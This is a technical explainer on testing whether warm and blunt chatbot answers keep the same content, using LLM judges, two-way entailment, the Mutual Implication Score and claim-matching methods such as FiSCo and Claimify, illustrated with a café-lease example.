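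### Prompting a language model as a judge

Describing the task to a large model and asking for a rating was the simplest method and got the best results in the table. Pauli and colleagues told Llama 3 that someone had rewritten a source sentence to be "more polite", or whichever style applied, and that content unrelated to the style should ideally stay the same. They gave it both sentences and asked for separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how well the rewrite preserved the meaning and how well it changed the style.

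Asking the judge to mark both content and style also checks that the tone changed. The judge's style marks had a correlation of 0.63 with the human marks on the new set, so the judge was less reliable on style than on content.

The preprint's appendix calls the judge a 70B model in the heading but names an 8B model underneath. The heading is probably right, because this judge easily beat the 8B version of the token-likelihood score, and according to the published abstract, that score beats a prompted judge of similar size.

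Small changes to the prompt mattered less on the new set than on some of the older data. Across four prompts, the correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 on the new set, but ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 on an older set of sentiment rewrites. Pauli and colleagues observe that the judge varied most where it agreed least with people. So if rewording the prompt changes many of the verdicts on a tester's data, the judge probably lacks a consistent standard for what counts as content there.

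Those four prompts differed in minor wording or in whether they asked for an explanation, and all of them asked for roughly the same thing. A change in the criterion itself can reverse a verdict. Take B and W2, and consider what a judge could reasonably conclude from each of these instructions:

- *Rate how similar the two answers are in meaning.* Both warn of money trouble around month five and urge some caution about the lease, so a fairly high mark is defensible.
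- *Rate whether the content unrelated to warmth is the same.* The judge could put "might want to" and "a little tight" down to warmth and give an even higher mark.
- *Say whether both answers tell the reader that her savings will run out and that she should not sign.* W2 does neither, so it fails.

The third instruction produces the right verdict partly because the tester already knew which claims to ask about. For general use, the prompt should at least state that a change from "will" to "might", or from an instruction to a suggestion, is a change of content. Without that rule, the judge may classify the same kind of change as tone in one pair and content in the next.

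*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter criterion to build a large collection of claims that differ only in framing. A small Llama model took 191,817 short factual claims from two fact-checking datasets and restated each one in five ways, for example as a matter of consensus or in emotional language. Each restatement had to keep the original assertion, add no new facts or sources, and answer the same implicit yes/no question.

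The yes/no rule is useful to borrow because it gives a judge something more definite to check than "similar meaning". For example, the answer to "Does the sender want the report by Friday?" is yes for both "Send me the report by Friday" and its very polite version, but no for the Monday version. The rule works best on a text with a single claim. An answer like B needs several questions, and a judge that uses only "Is there a problem with the café's finances?" will pass W2.

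A second small model then checked the restatements. It wrote a short rationale on whether the main assertion had changed and finished with PASS or FAIL. It rejected 77,162 of the 959,085 restatements, or about 8%, and consensus framings had the lowest pass rate. The paper's example of a consensus framing is "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." Taken literally, this is a claim about what people acknowledge, which may be why the model rejected these framings more often.

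The paper's emotional sample is a clearer problem because it leaves out Dallas: "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan". If Vaughan had been born in Houston, the original claim would be false but the emotional version would still be true, so they don't answer the same yes/no question. A judge who checks only whether the main assertion changed could easily miss this, since both versions are about where he was born. Dropping the city is the same kind of loss as dropping the $7,500 from W2.

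A 92% pass rate therefore measures how often one model approved another model's work, and isn't evidence that 92% of the restatements kept their content. The two models may well miss some of the same things because they are closely related. The verifier is a Llama model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained further.

De Lima and colleagues collected 2,400 human judgments of whether claims were true, not whether two versions made the same claim. Participants' acceptance of false claims varied with framing (p = 0.038), but their responses to true claims showed no reliable difference (p = 0.23). Even when a verifier correctly labels two versions as making the same claim, readers may believe one more readily than the other.

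### How far to trust a judge's verdict

Llama 3's 0.84 on politeness is impressive, but the errors it had to find were fairly crude. GPT-4o-mini created them by swapping, omitting or adding information, and none of its three instructions asked it to weaken a claim. W2 does omit a figure, much like one of the planted errors, but its worst fault is turning "will be gone" into "could get a little tight". We can't tell from the test set how often a judge would catch that change. The human ratings wouldn't settle it either, because the raters' instructions allowed changes that the style required.

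Planting obvious errors also makes a high correlation easier to get. Pauli and colleagues created large differences in how well the rewrites preserved their content, and a score that separates good rewrites from bad ones will do well on such data even if it is poor at separating rewrites of similar quality. For tone settings, the correlation could be closer to the values under 0.5 that Mukherjee and colleagues found for GPT-4 on ordinary outputs.

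Llama 3 dates from 2024, so a newer judge may do better, but recent results are mixed. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) tests metrics for text in a personalised style, in several languages. The best metric had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the human labels. LLM judges were the only metrics that added information on all four qualities examined, while word-based scores and smaller open models were largely redundant. This supports choosing a large judge over a small one, but not treating any judge's verdict as settled. The 0.56 is only a rough guide for tone settings, because the task is different and the figure covers more than content.

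Among the other metrics, only LaBSE, the sentence-embedding model that Pauli and colleagues used for their cosine score, added information that the open-weight judges missed, and it did so on one of the four qualities. A tester might therefore keep an embedding score as a secondary check, although its correlation of 0.05 on the politeness pairs is a reason to favor the judge's score when the two disagree.

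*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* also compares results when metrics rate each text separately and when they choose the better of two. It warns that the comparison is unfair because the second test used only cases where one paraphrase was distinctly better. Someone checking a judge on her own data could make the same mistake by picking only examples with obvious verdicts. Including some that she found hard to decide would help avoid this.

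Judges also have biases that can be confounded with tone. Researchers have found that they can rate text higher when it is long, formal or written by a model. A judge biased toward length could overrate W1, and a curt answer could lose marks for sounding rude. The order of the two answers may also affect the verdict, which a tester can check by swapping them and running the judge again. She can also leave out the labels "warm" and "blunt" to see whether they influenced the result. But she can't remove the tone itself without risking changes to the content she wants to compare.

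The test pairs are also much shorter than the answers a chatbot gives. A one-line email has little to get wrong besides the day, but with a long answer about a lease, a judge has to find every claim, match it with its counterpart, weigh any differences and combine them into a score from 1 to 5. A missing warning might lower the score by two points or not at all, depending on how much else is right.

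## Testing entailment in both directions

An NLI model predicts whether a second text is true if the first one is, which is a narrower task than rating their similarity from 1 to 5. Running it again with the texts swapped shows separately what a warm answer has lost and what it has added.

### From two texts to three probabilities

The model takes the first text, called the premise, as given and checks the second, called the hypothesis, against it. In *Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment*, Khobragade, Patel and colleagues (2019) describe a typical setup, which they built to grade machine translations. They further trained BERT, a language model from Google, on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

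The model is a cross-encoder, which means it receives both texts as one sequence with a marker between them. This lets it compare "month nine" in one text directly with "month five" in the other. A sentence-embedding model can't do this because it converts each text to a vector separately.

A final layer produces three numbers, one for each label, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For entailment, the formula is

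P(entailment) = e^(z_E) / (e^(z_E) + e^(z_N) + e^(z_C))

where z_E, z_N and z_C are the numbers for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Khobragade and colleagues' model chose the right label for 83.4% of MNLI's test pairs.

The probability is the model's confidence in the label, not the share of the hypothesis that the premise supports. If a premise supports nine of the ten claims in a hypothesis, the right label is still neutral, and a good model should assign entailment a probability near 0.

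An instruction such as "Do not sign the lease" is neither true nor false, and NLI models learn mostly from statements. A tester will probably get more reliable labels by rewriting the instruction as "You should not sign the lease" before running the model.

### What each direction tests

Suppose the warm answer is the premise and the blunt answer is the hypothesis. If entailment fails, the blunt answer contains a claim that the warm one omits or weakens. If the blunt answer is the premise instead, a failure means the warm answer added a claim or made one stronger. A contradiction also makes entailment fail, but the model gives it a separate probability, so the tester can tell it apart from a missing claim.

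The probabilities in this table are invented, but a good model should produce similar ones for the café answers. W2 appears without its two sentences of praise to isolate the effect of the weakening.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 (warm, same claims) | B (blunt) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B | W1 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| W2 (warm, weakened), no praise | B | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
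| B | W2, no praise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B-wrong (wrong month) | B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| B | B-wrong | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

W1 entails B because it contains every claim in B. B doesn't entail W1, since nothing in B supports the remark that the café is a lovely idea. B entails W2, but W2 doesn't entail B, because W2 makes weaker versions of B's firm claims.

The two entailment probabilities average 0.50 for both W1 and W2, even though one answer adds some kind words and the other omits the warning. A tester should therefore report the two directions separately.

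Deleting the praise from W1 too would make it pass in both directions and raise its average well above W2's. But averages would still hide other differences. A warm answer could keep all of B and add "most landlords will let you cancel in the first year", which may be false. It would fail only with B as the premise, so its average would again be about 0.50. The developer would need different fixes to prevent invented reassurance in one answer and missing warnings in the other.

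The praise needs deleting only when the warm answer is the hypothesis. When the warm answer is the premise, the praise can usually stay, because adding a remark to a text doesn't normally stop it from entailing what it did before. The test for lost warnings can therefore use the warm answer exactly as the model wrote it. This avoids the errors of a program that deletes social remarks, which will sometimes delete a claim along with them.

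### Turning two probabilities into one score

Researchers usually want a single score. The strictest rule passes a pair only if entailment is the most probable label in both directions. Graded scores combine the probabilities from the two directions. In *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer*, Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022) considered the product, the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean, and got their best results with the arithmetic mean. Khobragade and colleagues instead multiplied the odds, P / (1 − P).

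These rules can rank the same pairs differently, as some more invented probabilities show:

| Entailment, each direction | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Product | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 and 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 and 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 53 |

The product and the harmonic mean of the two entailment scores are close to 0 whenever one direction fails, which suits a test of content invariance because both directions must hold. The arithmetic mean is about 0.5 when only one direction fails. Human raters also give partial credit, which may be why the arithmetic mean matched their ratings best.

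Odds have no upper limit, so near-certainty in one direction can make up for failure in the other. In the last row, the model assigns entailment a very high probability in one direction and a very low one in the other, yet the product of odds is about ten times that of the pair above it. Khobragade and colleagues observed that pairs with one-way entailment generally scored low, which they considered too harsh in some cases because one translation was often just more general than the other. When comparing tone settings, however, a more general answer may be the problem, as when W2 leaves out the $7,500.

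All four rules give the same result when the two probabilities are swapped, so a combined score can't show whether an answer adds claims or omits them. It is only useful alongside the two separate scores.

### The Mutual Implication Score

Babakov and colleagues ran what was then the largest comparison of content scores. They tested 57 scores on 19 datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated or labelled for sameness of meaning. Nine datasets contained paraphrases and ten contained style transfer outputs. They also looked at 58 papers from the field and found that most still relied on word overlap.

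They also built a score of their own, the Mutual Implication Score (MIS), from an existing NLI model that had learned from four collections of labelled pairs. An ordinary two-way test runs such a model twice and combines the two entailment probabilities. MIS combines the results at an earlier stage:

1. The model reads the pair in one order and produces a vector, then reads it in the other order and produces a second vector.
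2. The program joins the two vectors end to end.
3. A new final layer turns the joined vector into one score for sameness of meaning.

Babakov and colleagues trained only the final layer and the last layer of the original model, using pairs of questions from the website Quora labeled for whether the two questions mean the same thing.

These are average Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

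| Score | Paraphrases | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| MIS | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Same NLI model, two directions averaged | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Best word-overlap score | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Average of all word-overlap scores | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Two-way entailment easily beat word overlap, and the extra training helped most on style transfer. MIS was the best single score for paraphrases. On style transfer, though, it agreed with people no better than the best sentence embedding or the best model trained directly on similarity ratings, both of which reached 0.55.

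The averages hide large differences between styles. MIS had a correlation of 0.69 for formality, 0.60 for older varieties of English, 0.50 for detoxification and 0.28 for sentiment. The low figure for sentiment isn't surprising, because a rewrite that turns a complaint into praise contradicts its source, and raters may overlook the contradiction if they know the system was supposed to change the sentiment.

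None of the 19 datasets covers politeness or warmth. Formality is the closest of the four styles, but making a sentence formal seldom requires softening a warning, so the 0.69 may be too high for tone settings. The datasets also predate current chat models. Pauli and colleagues later found that several scores that agreed well with human judgments on older outputs did badly on planted errors, and MIS may have the same weakness.

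The training data is another reason for caution. A model can learn from a pair of Quora questions that "How do I lose weight?" and "What is the best way to slim down?" are equivalent. But the data contains few warnings or predictions, so the model probably learns little from it about the difference between "will be gone" and "could get a little tight". MIS also returns only one number, so a tester can't tell from it which direction failed.

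Babakov and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank whole systems by how well they preserved content, using six of the style transfer datasets. MIS had the highest average rank correlation at 0.93, and BLEURT had 0.92. Averaging the two directions of the plain NLI model gave 0.83, and BLEU gave only 0.10. But MIS identified the best system in only three of the six datasets, while BLEURT did so in five.

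These correlations are much higher than those for single pairs because random errors tend to cancel out when a system's score is averaged over many sentences. Khobragade and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.957 for whole translation systems on 2014 data, against 0.871 for BLEU. A developer could therefore use a two-way score to compare the average effects of two warm settings, but would have much less reason to trust the score for any one answer.

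### When people and entailment disagree

Some researchers define paraphrase as two-way entailment. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, checked whether people's judgments fit this definition. They had 15 people write true and false sentences based on 13 statements about education, technology and language, and made 520 pairs from the results.

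Ten crowdworkers then judged each pair for each relation, in separate tasks so that one judgment would not influence another. For paraphrase, workers judged whether the two sentences had approximately the same meaning. For entailment, they judged whether the first sentence makes the second true, and did so for every pair in both orders. A label counted if at least 60% of the workers chose it.

The workers judged 160 pairs to be paraphrases. *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022), a thesis that reprints the study, reports that 64% of these pairs had entailment in both directions, 28% in only one, and 8% in neither. A test that requires two-way entailment would therefore reject more than a third of the paraphrases, even if its NLI model matched the workers' entailment labels perfectly. Conversely, 94% of the pairs with two-way entailment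 were also paraphrases.

Part of the gap may be noise. A two-way entailment needs a majority in two separate tasks, while a paraphrase needs a majority in only one. The workers also agreed with the majority somewhat less often on entailment (average kappa 0.61) than on paraphrase (0.67).

But some of the disagreements are about the strength of a claim. One pair is "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere." Eight of the ten workers called the sentences paraphrases, but most found no entailment in either direction. According to the study, having a higher chance of getting something doesn't mean getting it.

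W2 weakens B's warning in a similar way, so the entailment labels are the better guide for tone settings in such cases. The workers also accepted differences in detail, judging one sentence to be more specific than the other in 73% of the paraphrase pairs.

If the human raters in Babakov and colleagues' study overlooked weakened claims and missing details, an NLI model that detects them would agree with the raters less. Its correlation of about 0.5 with their ratings would then be partly due to the raters' oversights. Testing whether the model detects weakened warnings requires ratings from people who were told to look for them.

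Two-way entailment can also be too lenient. The workers judged that "Reading the Bible requires studying Latin" and "The Bible is written in Latin" entail each other, but didn't consider them paraphrases. Each sentence implies the other only under background assumptions, such as that nobody reads a translation.

The café question supplies this kind of background. Someone who knows that the owner has $7,500 in savings can calculate from "you will lose $1,500 a month" that the money will last five months, or calculate the monthly loss from the five months. But an answer that gives only the monthly loss still omits the warning she most needs, that her savings will run out in five months. A tester should decide in advance whether a claim counts as present when the reader would have to calculate it.

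### Short answers and long ones

Warm answers are often longer than blunt ones, and length alone can distort the result of a two-way test. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports this problem in research on uncertainty. A common way to find out whether a model is unsure of an answer is to sample several answers to the same question and see how much they disagree. Many methods use two-way entailment to decide whether two answers agree.

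Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of a set of general-knowledge questions from a small Llama model and kept those that an LLM judge marked as correct. They then paired each question's shortest correct answer with its longest, which gave 1,000 pairs. In their example, the short answer to who wrote *The Origin of Species* is "Charles Darwin", and the long one is a full sentence that also mentions 1859. The NLI model's entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291.

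They attribute this result to the extra detail in the long answer, which keeps the short answer from entailing it. That can account for only part of the result. If the long answer always entailed the short one and the short one never entailed the long one, the average would be 0.50. The actual average was 0.291, so the two directions add up to 0.582, and the long answers entailed the short ones with an average probability of at most 0.582.

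This is probably because many short answers aren't sentences. A reader can't tell what the answer "Charles Darwin" means without knowing the question. In another test, Hoche and colleagues paired complete sentences with the dataset's reference answers, which are usually bare names, and the NLI model's scores averaged just 0.265.

Their alternative is an encoder that reads each answer together with its question and turns the two into one vector. The score for a pair of answers is the cosine of their vectors. They trained the encoder in three steps:

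1. They sampled ten answers per question from the Llama model and had another model mark each one right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.
2. They formed triplets of two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question.
3. They adjusted the encoder until the two right answers were closer to each other than to the wrong one.

For right answers a and p and a wrong answer n, the quantity to minimise is

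loss = max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2)

where s is the cosine. The loss is 0 once the right pair scores at least 0.2 higher than the mixed pair. Because a wrong answer to the same question shares its topic and often its wording, the encoder has to rely on the words that actually answer the question.

The trained encoder's average score was 0.801 on the short and long pairs. On pairs where a model had replaced the correct fact with a false one, such as Alfred Wallace in place of Charles Darwin, its average score fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 afterwards. When Hoche and colleagues used the encoder in seven existing methods for detecting uncertain answers, results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons.

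For tone settings, however, 0.801 isn't necessarily a better score than 0.291. The long answer in the Darwin example adds a date, which is an extra claim under the definition of content invariance, so the short answer shouldn't entail the long one. Because the training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, the encoder learns to ignore such additions. It might also ignore a missing warning if the rest of the answer is right. And since the score is the same in both directions, it can't show whether the warm or the blunt answer contains more.

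The test may also overstate the encoder's accuracy. The encoder's training and test questions come from different parts of one dataset, and nearly all have a single short answer. Advice about a lease contains several claims and may have no reference answer to check it against. The average of 0.45 for false facts is also close to the 0.5 cut-off that Hoche and colleagues use to decide that two answers agree, so some contradictory pairs are probably counted as agreeing.

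A tester who prefers to keep the NLI model could rewrite fragments as full sentences, such as "Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*". Uncertainty researchers usually attach the question to the answers instead, but in the café example this could hide the missing warning. The question already gives the savings, costs and income, so a model good at arithmetic could derive "your savings will be gone by the end of month five" from the question alone. W2 would then appear to support a warning it doesn't contain.

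### Longer answers and their parts

Full chatbot answers are harder to test than pairs of sentences because they can exceed a model's input limit. Khobragade and colleagues set theirs at 128 tokens for both texts together. B and W1 total 79 words and should fit, but two answers of several hundred words would have to be cut short.

If the end of the premise is cut off, claims in the missing part will look like additions in the other answer. If the end of the hypothesis is cut off, the model never checks the missing part, and the pair may pass for that reason alone. Both B and W1 end with the advice not to sign, the claim a tester would least want to lose. Newer models accept longer inputs, but many were also trained mainly on pairs of sentences.

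Long texts are difficult even when they fit in the model's input, because one text entails another only if it supports every claim in it. Suppose a model recognises each matching claim with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. It would recognise all five claims of a short answer about 77% of the time, but all 20 claims of a long one only 36% of the time. For 20 claims in both directions, the figure is about 13%, so two detailed answers that match perfectly would usually look inconsistent.

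Dividing the hypothesis into small statements gives a verdict on each one instead of a single verdict on the whole. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, did this with 1,000 pairs from a well-known NLI dataset based on image captions. In one pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise entails one part of the hypothesis, that there are two people, and contradicts another, that they are men.

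Their rules connect the labels of the parts with the label of the whole:

- If the premise entails the whole hypothesis, it must entail every part.
- If it contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one part.
- If the label is neutral, at least one part must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

The rule for contradiction has exceptions in strict logic. "You can afford the lease or the oven, but not both" contradicts "you can afford the lease and the oven", but it contradicts neither "you can afford the lease" nor "you can afford the oven" on its own. So a few of the inconsistencies the rules detect may not be mistakes.

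Testing each part of B separately, with W2 as the premise, shows which claims W2 doesn't support. W2 entails the monthly costs and the income. The right label is neutral for the amount of the savings, the claim that they will be gone by the end of month five, and the advice not to sign. A single label for the whole answer would be neutral whether W2 had left out all three or only the $7,500.

Srikanth and Rudinger used the rules to test six language models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, all from 2024 or earlier. They prompted each model to label the whole hypothesis and then its parts. The labels were consistent with the rules for between 74% and 88% of the pairs, even though the captions are short and simple. Current models may well do better. Every model was less accurate when the label of the whole was worked out from the labels of the parts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.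 Splitting a text into parts therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result, though it makes the result easier to inspect. Claim-by-claim checks of whole answers depend on the same kind of inference from parts to whole.

Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign, because it was more common where the label for the whole was wrong. Llama 3 70B was consistent on 89.5% of the pairs it labelled correctly and on only 46.3% of those it got wrong. Given its accuracy of 87.7%, about 42% of its inconsistent verdicts were wrong, compared with about 7% of its consistent ones. For GPT-4o the difference was smaller, at roughly 24% and 10%. A tester with limited time for manual checks could start with the answers where the verdict on the whole is inconsistent with the verdicts on the parts.

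## Extracting and matching individual claims

Fact-checking researchers have turned the idea of checking a text in parts into a full procedure. For two answers in different tones, it has four steps:

1. Split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer. Researchers call this decontextualisation.
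3. Check each claim against the full text of the other answer and label it supported, contradicted or missing. These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral in NLI.
4. Count the labels in each direction.

A language model usually does the first two steps, and either a language model or a smaller NLI model does the third.

B, the blunt answer to the café owner, contains five claims:

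- The café owner has $7,500 in savings.
- The café's costs will be $4,000 a month.
- The café's income will be $2,500 a month.
- The café owner's savings will be gone by the end of month five.
- The café owner should not sign the lease.

B doesn't mention a café, so the extractor has to take that detail from the question. The model that checks the claims still shouldn't be given the question, because it could use it to fill in what W2 leaves out.

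| Compared with B | B's claims: supported / contradicted / missing | The other answer's claims: supported / contradicted / missing from B |
|---|---|---|
| W1 (warm, same claims) | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 2 |
| W2 (warm, weakened) | 2 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| B-wrong (wrong month) | 4 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |

B supports everything in W2 except the remarks about the lovely idea and the difficulty of looking at numbers, because a reader who accepts B would agree that money could get tight and that the lease needs another look. The claims missing from W2 show up only when B is checked against it, since W2 supports the costs and the income but not the savings, the date or the advice.

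Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, used part of this procedure on a problem close to tone settings. They asked three small open models the same questions with and without a trivial rule about wording, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". GPT-4o extracted 11 to 20 factual claims from each unrestricted answer and checked which ones also appeared in the restricted answer. Across 192 pairs, only 49.8% did. With a ban on bullet points, lists and dashes, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims, so comparing lengths would have missed most of the loss.

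The comparison ran in only one direction, so the figure doesn't show what the restricted answers added. The wording rule probably didn't cause the whole loss, since two unrestricted answers to the same question would also omit some of each other's claims.

### FiSCo

FiSCo (Fine-grained Semantic Comparison) is the closest existing algorithm to a full comparison of two tones. Xu, Wang and colleagues developed it at Amazon to detect bias, such as a model giving men and women different career advice, and describe it in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025). They ask a model the same question repeatedly, changing only the name or age of the person it concerns. A tester could change the tone setting instead.

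FiSCo relies on an existing tool, RefChecker, to split each answer into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "income / is / $2,500 a month". A Llama model extracts the triplets and checks each one against the other answer. FiSCo then pools the labels from both directions into one score:

S = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C)

E, N and C are the numbers of claims labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues normally set α to 1 and the other two to 0, which makes S the share of claims that the other answer supports.

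| Compared with B | Strict weights | Strict weights, social remarks left out | Neutral counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B-wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| W2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With strict weights, W1 ranks first, but its two kind remarks lower its score almost as much as the wrong month lowers B-wrong's. The ranking is clear when the remarks are left out.

The last column uses the weights that Xu and colleagues suggest for rewriting tasks, including changes of tone. They set β to 1 to allow some variation, so only contradictions lower the score. W2 gets full marks because it omits and weakens B's claims without contradicting any of them. A tester of tone settings should therefore use the strict weights instead. Xu and colleagues' own experiments also support a stricter setting. They advise keeping β below 0.8 because answers seldom contradict each other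 openly, so most of the subtle differences are found in the neutral claims.

Even the strict score can stay high when a long answer contains a serious error. If two answers have 20 claims each and disagree only about when the money runs out, S is 38/40, or 0.95. The tester should keep the list of unsupported claims along with the score.

Two answers can also differ by chance, so FiSCo compares groups of them. With k answers in each group, it scores the k² pairs that take one answer from each group and the k(k − 1) pairs from within a group. For k = 10, that makes 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. Welch's t-test then compares the averages:

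t = (mean between − mean within) / √(s_b²/N_b + s_w²/N_w)

Here s_b² and s_w² are the variances of the two sets of scores, and N_b and N_w are the numbers of pairs. A strongly negative t means that answers resemble their own group more than the other group. FiSCo reports a difference if the p-value is below 0.05. If the groups were tone settings, the pairs within a group would provide the same-tone baseline.

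To test FiSCo, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write three sets of ten answers to each question, two for the same persona and the third for a very different one, such as a professional with ten years of experience instead of a recent graduate. FiSCo detected the change of persona in about 75% of comparisons. But it also detected a difference between the two sets for the same persona in 33% to 37% of comparisons, although a test at the 0.05 level should do so in about 5%. Its overall accuracy was 0.70, slightly above the 0.67 of a comparison based on BLEU.

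The false alarms probably occur because the similarity scores aren't independent. Twenty answers produce 190 scores, and each answer contributes to 19 of them, so one odd answer shifts many scores. Welch's test treats the scores as 190 independent observations and therefore overstates the evidence. A tester could get a fairer p-value by repeatedly shuffling whole answers between the groups and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

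The similarity score did better than the group test. People judged which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third, and FiSCo's score matched their judgments in 80% of 383 cases. The best sentence embedding matched them in 77%, BERTScore in 76% and a count of shared words in 61%. On 600 synthetic pairs, where GPT-4o had deleted, contradicted, reworded or added known claims, FiSCo scored 0.91 and the best embeddings 0.83.

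The human judgments are a weak standard, however. Agreement between the two raters was low, with a kappa of 0.395. A third person settled disagreements, and the team discarded cases that remained unresolved after three rounds, so the hardest cases are probably missing.

FiSCo can detect a difference in content that BERTScore mostly misses. In one of the paper's examples, a model advises a woman to take a master's degree in computer science and a man to take one in engineering management. BERTScore gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.95, while FiSCo gives them 0.27.

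### Judging the extraction

A checker can only test the claims that the extractor outputs. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose three criteria for judging extractors used in automatic fact-checking.

Their first criterion is that the source must entail every extracted claim. An extractor fails if it turns W2's "money could get a little tight" into "money will get tight", because that makes the claim stronger.

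Coverage, the second, measures whether the extractor keeps the verifiable parts of a sentence and leaves out the rest. A language model first divides the sentence into elements and marks each one as verifiable or not. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor keeps both numbers and drops "iconic". An extractor that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" has correctly identified that the sentence contains a fact but omitted the numbers, which are the part worth checking.

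The third is decontextualisation, which people find hard to judge by eye. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete. But if Smith was talking only about electric vehicles, a fact-checker might find his objections to regulating something else and wrongly mark the claim as false. They therefore test the effect of the missing context:

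1. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible.
2. A search engine retrieves evidence for each version separately.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports each version. Missing context counts as a fault if the verdicts differ, or if the evidence for the short version fails to support the full one.

The third step has an exception. If the evidence for the full version doesn't support it but the evidence for the short version supports both versions, the short version did better.

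A tester can adapt this by replacing the search results with the other answer. Suppose the warm answer contains the sentence "You can afford the rent in the first year", and the blunt answer contains "You can afford the rent in the first year, but not after that." If the extractor reduces the first sentence to "The café owner can afford the rent", the blunt answer appears to contradict that claim. If the extractor keeps "in the first year", the blunt answer supports the claim.

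Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Extractor | Claims | Entailed by the source | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out | Passed the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
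| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful to the source, but it misses nearly half of the verifiable content. It would seem the best of the four extractors if we looked only at the quality of its claims. All four failed the context test for about a fifth of their claims.

A language model applied all three criteria, and the researchers checked samples of its output. Its entailment labels conflicted with theirs in 5 of 80 cases. They had first tried an existing NLI model, whose labels conflicted with theirs in 32 cases in one configuration and 12 in another.

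Claimify gets its results partly by being cautious. It selects the verifiable content of each sentence, checks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence into claims. If it can't resolve an ambiguity from the question and the surrounding text, it skips the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. A fact-checker may prefer this to checking a claim that nobody made. But a warm answer may be vaguer than a blunt one, and Claimify would drop the vague sentences from the comparison, even though vagueness is one of the differences the tester is looking for.

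### Advice that never becomes a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson count it as a success when an extractor leaves out unverifiable content, and their instructions to annotators list opinions, interpretations, speculation and advice as unverifiable. This makes sense for fact-checking, since no search result can show that "Do not sign the lease" is true. For tone settings it is the most serious problem, because verdicts and advice are the parts of an answer that a warm rewrite is most likely to soften.

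Claimify discards a suggestion to use public transport or walk instead of renting a car. In a sentence about threatened organisms, it keeps the threats, such as logging and climate change, but deletes the warning that the organisms "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts".

Such an extractor would keep the savings, costs and income from B and drop the advice. It might also drop the date when the money runs out as speculation, and B and B-wrong would then produce identical lists. If a version of W2 mentioned the $7,500 but still softened the warning and the advice, all three remaining facts would match in both directions, and FiSCo's strict score would be 1.00.

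VeriScore, which also extracts verifiable claims, would have the same problem. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so they usually extract something from those sentences anyway. They score poorly in the table for this, but it may make them more useful for comparing tones. However, the source doesn't support about 11% of the claims DnD extracts.

It is unclear how much of an answer's advice FiSCo extracts. Many of the answers that Xu and colleagues compared contain advice, for example on negotiating a salary, and a triplet such as "the employee / should research / average pay" can express it. But Xu and colleagues break down their results by gender, race and age, so the results don't show whether RefChecker extracts advice as reliably as facts.

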